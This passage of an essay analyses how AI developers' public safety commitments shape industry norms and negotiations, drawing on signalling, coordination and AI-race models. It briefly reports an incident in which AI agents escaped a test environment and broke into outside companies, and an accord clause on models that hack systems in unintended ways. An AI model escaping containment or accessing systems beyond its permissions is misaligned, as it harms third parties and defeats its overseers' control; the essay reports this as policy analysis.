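# How early public commitments by AI developers shape later norms and negotiations

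## What an early public commitment is, and which ones AI developers have made

AI developers have been publishing promises about safety, release and use since 2018. Some early promises named uses of AI that the company would refuse. Later ones set out tests the company would run before releasing a model, and in 2026 a few concerned how fast it would build the next one. For most of that time no law required any of this. California, New York and the European Union have since made rules that cover some of the same ground, and the White House has twice gathered the leading companies to make joint promises. It is unclear how much the early promises contributed to these later developments, many of which might have happened anyway. Rivals may have copied the promises, lawmakers may have built on them, and a company that has bound itself in public may bargain differently with governments and competitors.

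Most of the promises come from frontier developers, the companies that train some of the most capable AI models. The American developers that appear most often are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google (whose main AI laboratory is Google DeepMind), Meta and xAI.

### The main terms

A public commitment is a developer's published statement that it will or will not do something, which outsiders can later hold it to. For example, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic, the company he runs, to taking in embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside a developer with access like an employee's. A statement of values, such as a declaration that AI should benefit everyone, does not count as a commitment because outsiders have nothing to check.

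A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. These frameworks consist largely of if-then commitments, which are promises that certain safeguards will be in place if a model reaches a stated capability. Anthropic, for example, promised to add stricter protections against misuse and against theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) if the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic (2026) reports that it switched on the first set of these stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), in May 2025.

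A norm is a practice that most developers follow and expect one another to follow, whether or not a law requires it. Publishing a safety framework is probably the best AI example. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 companies that adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's after 2023. This count establishes only the practice. The expectation is harder to observe, and shows up mainly when people complain about a developer that has no framework.

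A reversal occurs when a developer withdraws or weakens its own public commitment. Google pledged in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance and removed the pledge in 2025, as Wildeford recounts in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*. A reversal can also be partial. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause but kept all its existing safeguards.

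### Five ways in which commitments differ

Promises that look alike in a press release can bind companies very differently. How strongly a promise binds depends mostly on how specific it is, whether it is conditional on what others do, how easily the company can revoke it, whether outsiders can check it, and how much the company gives up by keeping it.

It is easier to see when a developer has broken a specific promise. Anthropic's current policy commits it to publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and anyone can check whether it has. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, by contrast, companies are to have robust internal controls, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Two companies could do very different things and both claim to comply. Even a precisely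 worded promise can be hard to check, because someone still has to measure what was promised. Anthropic found its capability thresholds far more ambiguous in practice than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies didn't resolve this, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished.

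The "if" in an if-then commitment concerns what a model can do, but some promises also depend on what rival companies do. These may contain an escape clause, which releases a developer from its promise under stated conditions, usually that a rival has not made the same promise. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy had one in a footnote, and Williams and Freund point out that it made all of the policy's commitments conditional in principle. They also write that Anthropic previously promised strong safeguards that it could lower if competitors lagged, while the 2026 version promises weaker safeguards that Anthropic will raise if competitors raise theirs or if it has a clear lead.

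Revoking a commitment is usually easy, since the company that wrote the policy can rewrite it. Karnofsky, who led the work on the 2026 version of Anthropic's policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic could always do this, though readers could easily get the impression that it had bound itself. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five editions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. A new edition isn't necessarily weaker, but no regulator or rival had to agree to any of them. The White House accord has a similar limit. President Trump called it morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

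Promises about work inside a company are harder for outsiders to check than promises to publish something. Anyone can read a published framework, but very few people can see whether a company has started a training run. When Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had delayed one, a commenter under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company might have finished one round of pretraining (the first and longest stage of building a model) and planned to spend those weeks on later stages anyway. Another commenter replied that somebody inside would blow the whistle on a fake pause. That commenter may be right, but relying on whistleblowers is a weaker check than an inspection.

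Promises vary greatly in how much a company must give up to keep them. If the sceptical commenter was right, Anthropic gave up very little by delaying, but if it would otherwise have been training, six weeks was a real sacrifice in a race where, by Amodei's estimate, the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic describes its ASL-3 safeguards as manageable for one company acting alone, but cites a judgement by the research organisation RAND that security good enough to stop the most capable state attackers is not currently possible. Signalling theory, which the next section covers, explains why a promise that demands more of a company may be more believable.

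Here is a rough rating of two Anthropic promises on all five features. The first, in force from 2023 to February 2026, was to pause development if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place. The second, made in September 2026, is to take in embedded evaluators.

| Feature | Promise to pause | Promise of embedded evaluators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specific? | Partly: early thresholds were detailed, later safeguards largely undefined | Largely: it covers who comes in, with what access and for what purpose |
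| Depends on others? | Yes, through the escape clause | No |
| Easy to revoke? | Yes, by revising the policy | Yes on paper, though the evaluators would notice at once |
| Checkable from outside? | Poorly: Anthropic judged whether a model had crossed a threshold | Well: an outside organisation knows whether it has the access |
| Cost of keeping it? | Very high if triggered, little before then | Moderate and continuous |

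The more demanding promise also depended on rivals and was harder for outsiders to check. This is probably not a coincidence, because a company that could lose its position by keeping its word has a strong reason to want a way out. Anthropic dropped the promise, arguing that pausing alone would let less careful developers take the lead. Judging how strong a promise is therefore requires looking at its other features as well as how dramatic it is.

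### The main commitments, 2018 to 2026

| Date | Commitment | Made by | Content in brief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 April 2018 | OpenAI's Charter | OpenAI | To stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to building general AI, and assist it |
| 7 June 2018 | Google's AI Principles | Google | No AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates accepted norms |
| 14 February 2019 | GPT-2's staged release | OpenAI | To hold back the full language model and release larger versions in steps |
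| 21 July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | Seven companies | Testing before release, security, marking of AI-made content |
| 19 September 2023 | Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic | The first safety framework, built on if-then commitments |
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul commitments | Sixteen companies | To publish a safety framework |
| 24 February 2026 | Responsible Scaling Policy, third version | Anthropic | Drops the promise to pause, adds regular risk reports |
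| 28 July 2026 | "Pacing the Frontier" statement | More than 1,000 employees of frontier developers | Asks the US government to support tools for slowing AI development |
| 29 September 2026 | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Six companies, with President Trump | Internal controls, internal checks, outside audits, board oversight |
| 30 November 2026 | Training delay | Anthropic | Delays pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks |

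Not all of these commitments fit the definition neatly. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), AI company employees, some of them very senior, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping development. The statement bound no company, but it matters here because officials and executives have since referred back to it. Anthropic's training delay was already under way when Lotz (2026) reported it in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, so only the remaining weeks count as a promise. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 was as much an action as a promise.

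Wildeford, an AI policy analyst, describes a path that such promises often take. A company adopts an internal policy, governments and companies turn similar policies into joint commitments, the practice becomes an industry standard, and legislators write it into law if too few companies follow it or if it proves insufficient. He compares this with aviation, where airlines' voluntary practices preceded federal rules. His AI examples are Anthropic's policy for the first step and the White House and Seoul commitments for the second. The Seoul commitments fit this order because they came eight months after Anthropic's policy, but the White House commitments came two months before it.

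### Why influence is hard to prove

Even when an early promise came before a norm, the two can match for several reasons. One is that the promise caused the norm. Anthropic says its own policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and that the principles behind such policies helped inform California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. Anthropic has an interest in claiming credit, but Williams and Freund broadly agree, writing that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's.

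I'd still expect some of the resemblance to have other sources.

Google DeepMind published its framework on 17 May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's and four days before Google signed the Seoul commitments, which called for such a document. Google DeepMind may have been imitating Anthropic or preparing for Seoul, and the timing is consistent with both.

Two promises can also resemble each other because the same event prompted both. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. "Pacing the Frontier" appeared a week later. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said after the breach that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September Amodei named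 the breach as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. The White House accord, ten weeks after the disclosure, included a term on models that hack or access systems in unintended ways, and Mascellino connects it to incidents at three of the signatories. The breach could have prompted all of these statements, so similarities between their texts don't show that one inspired the next.

The breach may explain why so many people spoke out that summer, while earlier texts explain the words they chose. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Anthropic had argued in June, before the disclosure, that the world lacked the tools to pace AI development deliberately. The July statement makes nearly the same point, and Amodei's September essay links to the statement and uses its phrase "pacing the frontier". Officials also responded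 to both the breach and the statement. In a press statement, *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, US congressman Gottheimer (2026) endorses the employees' letter but gives the hacking incidents as his first reason for mandatory rules.

A company may also promise what it already expects the law to require. Such a promise adds little to what the company would have to do anyway, earns some goodwill, and gives the company a say in the wording. The signatories of the White House accord acknowledged that turning its terms into law over time might make sense. If Congress did so, the accord would appear to have led to the law, even if the companies had signed because they expected one.

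Lobbying makes it even harder to tell whether a commitment influenced a later law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five principles for legislation and presents Anthropic's voluntary actions as first steps towards following them. If a similar law passes, Anthropic's practice will have come first, but the campaign for the law may have done more to get it passed than the company's example. Similarly, OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* cites developers' adoption of the earlier White House voluntary commitments among the existing building blocks for federal rules. This shows that a company used a past promise as an argument, but not that the argument persuaded anyone.

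Better evidence would trace the steps between an early commitment and a later norm. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices drew them, and that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. This mechanism is plausible, but Amodei has an interest in believing it, and he names no company or practice. Stronger evidence would include testimony from rivals who changed course, distinctive wording from a commitment that reappears in a later document, or drafts that show where a clause came from.

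Reversals are another test of a company's influence. If other developers keep a practice only because one company set the example, some of them should loosen it when that company does. Williams and Freund worried about this after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. A practice that survives the reversal is harder to interpret, since developers may by then be keeping it because of a law, a customer or habit.

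## Theory: when a public statement changes what rivals and governments do

Reversing a promise should loosen rivals' practices only if the promise had influenced those practices in the first place. Game theorists, who study decisions whose results depend on what others decide, have asked since the 1950s how a mere statement can have such influence, though mostly in examples about job applicants, hunters and heads of state. In their models, listeners may learn from a statement what kind of speaker they are dealing with. A statement may also help several parties settle on a course that each would take if the others did, or commit the speaker in a way that helps it in a negotiation.

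### Why listeners believe some promises

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker can make, and later go back on, without penalty. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) illustrates it with a job applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability while the employer does not. If able people enjoy the demanding job and less able people dread it, Sally has no reason to lie, and the employer can just ask her. But if the demanding job pays better and everyone wants it, she will claim high ability whatever the truth, so the employer learns nothing from her answer. Safety claims look more like the second case, since careful and careless developers both want customers and officials to think they are careful.

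The two sides' interests often partly overlap. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an informed party who sends a message to someone who then acts on it. In equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone, the informed party reports only a range that contains the truth, and the messages are more informative when the two sides' interests are closer.

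Suppose a developer knows how risky its model is on a scale from 0 to 1, and the government considers every value equally likely. The government wants rules exactly as strict as the risk, while the developer wants them 0.1 looser. If the developer could name any number, it would understate the risk, the government would correct for this, and the numbers would no longer be informative. But the developer can still credibly say whether the risk is above or below 0.7. The government sets strictness at 0.35 if told the risk is below 0.7, and at 0.85 if told it is above. A developer with a true risk of 0.75 would like strictness of 0.65, which is closer to 0.85 than to 0.35, so it tells the truth. If the developer wants rules looser by 0.25 or more, no statement it makes about the risk is credible.

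Vague wording may be the most that a company with mixed motives can credibly convey. The loose terms of the White House accord therefore don't prove bad faith, though they would also suit a company that planned to change nothing.

Every cheap-talk model has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which listeners ignore what the speaker says, so the speaker has no reason to say anything meaningful. Farrell and Rabin find this implausible between people who share a language. They think listeners start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

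For a safety promise the answer to that question depends heavily on what happens to a company that breaks one. Say that announcing the promise earns a developer 5 points' worth of trust. Keeping it costs a careful developer 2, because it does most of the work anyway, and a careless developer 10. A breach that outsiders detect costs the developer a, and they detect it with probability q. The careful developer gains 3 by promising and keeping its word. The careless one would lose 5 that way, so its real choice is between silence, worth 0, and a promise it means to break, worth 5 minus q times a. It stays silent only if q times a exceeds 5, and only then does the promise separate the two types. With a = 8:

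| Chance of detection (q) | Expected penalty (q × a) | Careful developer | Careless developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | Promises, then breaks its word | Promises, then breaks its word |
| 0.5 | 4 | Promises and keeps its word | Promises, then breaks its word |
| 0.8 | 6.4 | Promises and keeps its word | Stays silent |

The promise separates them at q = 0.8 but not at q = 0.5, and the threshold is q = 0.625. The wording and the penalty are the same in both rows, so the difference comes entirely from better inspection.

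"Fails" is slightly too strong for the middle row, because sensible listeners would trust a promise less if careless developers were also making it. Suppose half of all developers are careful, and the trust a promise earns is 5 times the share of careful developers among those who promise. At q = 0.5, the outcome is stable when a quarter of the careless developers promise. Four in five promisers are then careful, a promise earns 4 points, and a careless developer gains exactly as much from bluffing as it loses. Listeners learn something from a promise, but they can't be sure that any particular developer who makes one is careful.

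The careless developer's cost of 10 does not appear in the condition because that developer never intends to adopt the safeguards. Making a promise more demanding therefore does not in itself make it more believable. Requiring the safeguards before granting trust does help. The careful developer accepts a cost of 2 to gain 5, but the careless one would face a cost of 10, so only the careful one adopts the safeguards, even if nobody could ever catch a breach. Anthropic's old promise to pause was demanding in the less useful way, because it required little of the company until a model triggered it.

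### Who imposes the penalty

In international relations, the penalty for breaking a public promise or threat is called an audience cost. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994) models a crisis between two states in which each leader can attack, back down or escalate at any moment, and the penalty for backing down grows the longer the public confrontation lasts. Leaders reveal how much they care about the dispute by letting this penalty grow. In the model, the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down, and visible military strength has no direct effect once the crisis has begun.

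Applied to AI, this implies that a developer whose staff and customers would punish a reversal can make more believable promises than a richer developer whose audience doesn't mind. The next section examines whether real audiences punish people who back down. The analogy is weaker because some of a company's audience, such as investors, may welcome a reversal, and because a developer can rewrite its policy before breaching it. In the worked example, this gives the careless developer a third option, which is to promise, collect the 5 points, and later withdraw the promise openly. Detection is then certain, so q no longer matters, and the promise separates the two types only if the penalty for open withdrawal is more than 5 points. It would fail to separate them if audiences punished secret breaches but tolerated open revisions.

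Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways leaders can gain credibility. They tie their hands when they create an audience cost that they will incur only if they fail to follow through. They sink costs when they spend at the start, for example by mobilising troops. In his model, leaders never bluff with either signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, even though that creates a greater risk of war.

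The worked example shows part of the appeal of tied hands. Spending that hurts both developers equally can't show which one is careful, because any sum large enough to deter the careless developer would also deter the careful one. A penalty for breaking a promise can, because it falls only on the developer that breaks it. But the commitment still binds when circumstances change, so a developer that has bound itself to slow down may have to do so just when a less careful rival is about to overtake it.

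Fearon himself found the absence of bluffing puzzling, because real leaders sometimes bluff. One possible reason is that a single act can have several effects. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilising troops costs money whatever happens and also raises the chance of winning a war. Bluffing becomes possible in a model that includes both effects. Security against model theft is probably similar. It is expensive and makes a promise of strong safeguards easier to keep, but it also protects trade secrets, so even a careless developer has its own reasons to pay for it.

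### *Decoding Intentions* and the delayed release of Claude

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied these ideas to AI. It defines a costly signal as a statement or action for which the sender will suffer a loss if it backs down. Strictly, that definition fits only tied hands, because the sender bears sunk costs whether or not it keeps its word. The report nonetheless covers four kinds of costly signal, following the political scientist Kai Quek, who added the last two in the table to Fearon's pair.

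| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Example for AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks the promise | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Repeatedly, after the announcement | Continuing verification of AI systems, or accounting for chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At the start, with a chance to win some back later | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

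Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* reports experiments in which each of the four mechanisms made a sender more credible when the costs were high. Reducible costs, which are paid up front but can be offset later, could do so even when they were low. If this holds for companies, an AI developer that pays for interpretability research might gain credibility from the spending even if it later recovers the money through better products.

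The report's best-known passage concerns Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT in November 2022. The report counts this as an installment cost, because Anthropic gave up revenue while it waited, and presents the delay as a way of promoting industry norms. It contrasts this with the system card that OpenAI published with GPT-4 in March 2023, which described the model's risks and how the company had tested for them. Researchers liked the card, but the report judges it less successful as a signal of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. After that launch, competitors sped up or bypassed their own safety and ethics reviews, and Google set up a fast-track "green lane" for product approvals.

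Anthropic's delay in releasing its product partly fits the theory, because giving up revenue is harder to fake than a statement. But the delay is a convincing signal only if waiting would have cost a careless company much more, and a young company with a small sales operation gives up less by waiting than its later revenue suggests. Outsiders also couldn't see the unreleased product, so almost nobody received the signal for most of the period. The delay didn't stop the rush that followed ChatGPT either. It is reasonable evidence of Anthropic's intentions in 2022, but weak evidence that one company's restraint leads others to hold back.

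The report became part of a dispute at OpenAI because Toner also sat on the nonprofit board that controlled the company. The fullest account is the Star-Advertiser's *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, a reprint of a New York Times report. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Toner to say that the paper could cause problems while the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. She described it as merely academic and offered to write the board an apology, and he accepted the offer. He then emailed OpenAI's executives that he had reprimanded her and that they disagreed about the damage. According to people with knowledge of the calls, he also told other directors that Tasha McCauley, a fellow board member, wanted Toner gone. McCauley called that "absolutely false", and an OpenAI spokesperson replied that this differed significantly from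 Altman's recollection.

In November 2023 the board fired Altman, who returned within days, and Toner left the board. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, reports that Toner accused Altman of lying to directors to push her out. Altman called his handling of the dispute "ham-fisted" but denied manipulating anyone, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, which summarises a New Yorker article. By Toner's account, the board was already seriously discussing Altman's removal when the paper on signalling appeared, so it would be wrong to say that the paper got him fired. Robertson and Lopatto (2026), covering Elon Musk's court battle with Altman, report her testimony that a pattern of behaviour, rather than any single action, led to the firing.

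Altman's reaction matters for the theory because he evidently thought that an unflattering comparison with a rival's safety record could hurt OpenAI while a regulator was watching. That suggests the trust described in the worked example has some value to a real developer, although much of the damage he feared may have come from the author's seat on OpenAI's board.

### Slowing down together

So far the listener has wanted to know whether the speaker is careful. Rivals deciding whether to slow down face a different problem, because each one's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Two labs might, for example, have the following payoffs.

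| | The other lab slows | The other lab races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A lab that slows gets | 4 | 0 |
| A lab that races gets | 3 | 2 |

Both labs prefer slowing together to any other outcome, but a lab that slows alone does worst. If a lab thinks the other will slow with probability p, slowing is worth 4p and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so slowing is the better choice when p is above 2/3. At p = 0.5, the lab races even though it would prefer a joint slowdown. If a declaration by the other lab raises its estimate to 0.75, it slows, although the declaration hasn't changed the payoffs.

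More labs make this harder. If one lab racing is enough to ruin the arrangement for everyone and each lab decides independently, a company with five rivals needs to be about 92% confident that each of them will not race. The White House accord has six signatories, so under these assumptions, declarations by one or two of them would provide little of the confidence needed.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argue that competition may lead AI companies to invest too little in safety even when all of them would prefer a more careful industry. They list five factors that make cooperation more likely. The first is trust, which is p in the example. The other four correspond to the example's payoffs: a large benefit from cooperating together (the 4), a small loss from cooperating alone (the 0), a small gain from exploiting a cooperator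 (the 3) and a bad result when nobody cooperates (the 2). Changing any one of these payoffs by one point in the direction that favors cooperation lowers the threshold for p from 2/3 to 1/2. A public commitment mostly affects trust, while joint research or shared security could reduce the loss from being the only careful company.

The game theorist Robert Aumann raised an objection to this reasoning in 1990. A lab that plans to race gets 3 if the other lab slows and 2 if it doesn't, so it also wants the other to slow and would make the same declaration as a sincere lab. Farrell and Rabin state the point with two tests. A message is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. "We will slow down" passes the first test, since a lab that expects the other to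 slow does best by slowing too, but fails the second, since a lab that plans to race also wants to be believed.

Farrell and Rabin acknowledge that this argument is strong but still suspect that talk will do a good deal to help the two sides cooperate. Their example closest to AI is one firm telling a rival that it will cut output if the rival does. That message isn't self-signalling either, since each firm gains when the other cuts. Yet competition law forbids such conversations on the suspicion that they work, and experiments generally support that suspicion. Farrell and Rabin also note that people lie less than the theory suggests.

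Suppose half of all labs plan to slow and all of those declare it. If every lab that plans to race also declares, the declaration leaves p at 0.5. If only half of them are willing to lie, p rises to 2/3, the point at which slowing breaks even. Aumann's objection is therefore decisive if every would-be racer will lie, but it loses much of its force once most of them refuse to make an outright false statement. AI companies fall somewhere between these cases, and employees who know the real plan probably make lying riskier.

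If the lone racer's payoff rises from 3 to 5, each lab does better by racing whatever the other does (5 against 4, or 2 against 0), and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. A lab's declaration that it will slow achieves nothing, because a rival that believes it will still do better by racing. A promise to slow if the other lab slows can still work, provided the other lab can verify it. The other lab can then no longer be the only racer, so it must choose between slowing together for 4 and racing together for 2. The first lab also needs to be believable, because it could gain a point by racing once the second has slowed. An expected penalty above 1 removes that temptation, as does a check quick enough that neither lab can get ahead before the other responds. This is the theoretical case for outside inspectors and embedded evaluators. Many real escape clauses also depend on what a rival does,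 but the developer itself judges whether the rival has complied.

Repeated interaction can substitute for a penalty if it is likely enough to continue. In this game, labs that cooperate until one of them cheats, and race forever after, can sustain a joint slowdown as long as each thinks the chance of another round is at least 1/3. Two cement firms would easily meet that condition. It is much less safe to assume for AI developers if they believe that whoever gets ahead at the decisive moment stays ahead, because there would then be no later round in which to punish cheating.

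Labs that agree to slow down still have to decide together how to do it. Thomas Schelling observed in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people who need to make the same choice without talking often succeed by picking the option that stands out, which he called a focal point. When he asked people where they would go to meet someone in New York without having agreed on a place, the most common answer was Grand Central Station. An early published framework may become a focal point too. Rivals could adopt its structure because everyone has seen it and expects others to use it, even if they aren't persuaded that it is the best one available.

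Farrell and Rabin think economists make too much of focal points, since people who can talk will usually find something better. In their example, the obvious place to meet in a town is a bad diner at the railway station. But they add that when several people are talking and each favours a different plan, a rigid convention may serve them better than more talk. This is a mixed prospect for AI developers, because Anthropic's first framework gave the industry something to converge on, but that included its ambiguous capability thresholds.

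### Binding oneself in a negotiation

Schelling also showed that a negotiator can gain by giving up options. In his example, a buyer values a house at $20,000, and nobody else would pay more than $15,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. The seller knows this and does best to accept $16,000. The bet works only if the seller can see it and the forfeit exceeds the $4,000 the buyer gains by paying $16,000. With a smaller forfeit, he would still be willing to pay a little more.

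A developer that has told its staff and customers it will never supply AI for some use can cite that commitment when negotiating with a government. If the staff would leave over a concession, the developer can truthfully say it can't agree, which is a stronger position than saying it would rather not. Governments make such commitments too, such as a minister's public vow to sign only contracts without restrictions.

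If both sides bind themselves this way, they can lose a deal that both wanted. Suppose two developers are negotiating over a joint slowdown worth 10 points in total. If neither binds itself, they split it 5 and 5. If one binds itself to accept no less than 7, it gets 7 and the other gets 3. If both do so, there is no deal and both get 0. Binding is the better choice for either developer if it thinks the other will bind with a probability below 0.4. If each independently binds with a probability of 0.4, the deal fails 16% of the time.

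Each side's incentive to hurry makes this worse, because whoever visibly commits first leaves the other to choose between 3 and nothing. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, describes this in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019). He worries that agents, including future AI systems, will commit before they have thought much about the consequences or learned what others have committed to, since learning that a rival is already committed can only weaken their own position. Two such agents may find that they have made irreversible and incompatible demands. Company policies are far easier to revise, so today's developers face a milder danger. Their leaders may announce a position before talks begin and then be unable to compromise without embarrassment.

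Farrell and Rabin cite a result by Rabin that with enough rounds of cheap talk, each side can expect at least what it would get under the other side's favourite arrangement, because it can always give in. In the example, each developer can therefore expect at least 3 points. Once both have bound themselves, neither can give in, and each gets 0. A promise that is easy to revoke is a poor signal of good intentions, but it may be a safer opening position than a binding one when norms are still unsettled.

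### Models of an AI race

Most formal work on AI competition starts from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) sets out the model's assumptions. Each developer has a given capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which determines how likely its AI is to avoid disaster. Precautions slow development, so a developer's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A disaster leaves everyone with a payoff of 0. Each developer is tempted to cut safety to improve its chances of winning, and when it does, its rivals have more reason to cut theirs.

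In a simple example, two developers know each other's capabilities, and one is ahead by 0.3. Winning safely is worth 1, and seeing the other win safely is worth 0.5. If the leader chooses safety of 0.9, the follower can choose just under 0.6 and win. That is worth about 0.6 to the follower, compared with 0.45 for letting the leader win. The leader therefore has to cut its safety to 0.6, where the follower no longer gains by undercutting it, and the chance of disaster is 40%.

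If the leader instead binds itself to a safety level of 0.7, the follower drops to just under 0.4 and wins, and the chance of disaster rises to about 60%. If the leader binds itself to full safety, it still loses, but the follower needs to drop only to about 0.7 to win, so the chance of disaster falls to 30%. In this example, a modest promise by one side is therefore worse than none, while a very strong one helps everybody except the company that made it, whose payoff falls from 0.6 to 0.35. A verifiable promise to match the follower's precautions does better than either. With both sides at full safety, the leader gets 1 and the follower 0.5, compared with 0.6 and 0.3 in the race.

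Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman find that extra competitors and greater hostility between them can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. They also find that the danger grows as developers learn more about one another's capabilities, because a developer that knows how far behind it is can work out how much safety to give up. This is a problem for public commitments, since many are promises to publish such information. But in the paper's model, knowledge of a rival's capabilities is useful only for racing, whereas in the coordination game above, labs need to observe each other to slow down at all. It is probably better for developers to disclose their precautions than how far ahead they are, where they can separate the two.

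The Windfall Clause paper adds to this model a public promise by developers to give away a large part of any enormous profits from AI. The promise shrinks the gap between winning and losing, so there is less to gain by cutting safety. In the example above, if seeing the other developer win were worth 0.7 of a win instead of 0.5, the leader would no longer gain by cutting safety. According to the paper, making the promise benefits firms in a wide range of scenarios. The promise would still have to be enforced against what would then be the most powerful company in the world.

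A second family of models follows many developers over time and lets them copy whichever strategy earns more. *To regulate or not* (2019), by The Anh Han's research group, models developers who need a certain number of rounds to reach dominance in some field. Safe developers give up some payoff each round and move at normal speed, while unsafe ones keep that payoff, move faster and risk a setback that hits only them. When the race is short, the final prize is far larger than any other payoff and unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the industry as a whole does better with safe behaviour once the risk of a setback exceeds about 33%. But copying leads developers to behave safely only once the risk exceeds about 78%. Between those figures, they end up racing unsafely although all would be better off if none did. Below 33%, forcing everyone to be safe leaves the industry worse off in this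 model.

Han and colleagues added promises in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021). Developers can agree to act safely or stay out and do as they like, and peers or an institution sanction those who break the agreement. Punishing all risky behaviour can suppress risks worth taking, whereas voluntary commitments with sanctions gave socially beneficial results in all the short-race scenarios the group considered. This is the most favourable formal result for voluntary commitments, but it assumes sanctions, which most real commitments lack. The sanction plays the same role as q times a in the first worked example. Without it, a pledge in the model is only a message that unsafe developers could also send freely.

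Recent papers disagree about what kind of game AI developers are playing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that fear of coming second can override the usual advice to delay an irreversible investment that may go badly wrong, however large the catastrophe. For example, suppose a rival will launch anyway, with a 10% chance of a disaster that hits everyone, and launching first doesn't change that chance. Being first is worth 3 and being second is worth 1. The expected loss from the disaster is the same either way, so the developer does better by launching first. Announcing restraint is useless in this case unless it makes the rival less likely to launch.

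In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the danger can depend on when a developer launches. In one variant, a developer benefits from waiting slightly longer if the risk falls fast enough to outweigh what it loses by launching later while its rivals' launch dates stay fixed. A joint commitment would delay the rivals too and reduce that loss, so developers that would never wait alone might agree to a joint delay.

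*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the payoffs that would make the race a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side should speed up whatever the other does. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) The paper argues that racing sacrifices safety and makes opponents more likely to race, and that people may overestimate what the winner gets. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, similarly argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

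If these critics are right, the lone racer's payoff is closer to 3 than to 5, and a plain declaration may be enough to start a slowdown. If it is closer to 5, developers need inspections and penalties first. Developers may not know the true payoff, and one that believes it is 5 will race even if it is 3. Public statements could therefore matter by changing what rivals think they would win, an effect that most of these models leave out.

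## Experiments on promises, pledges and backing down

A promise separates careful developers from careless ones only if breaking it seriously hurts the developer, and game theory can't determine how much it does. Most of the measurements come from surveys in which Americans judge an imaginary president and from laboratory games in which students make promises to strangers. Neither setting is much like an AI company, so applying the results to AI requires some argument.

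### Backing down in front of voters

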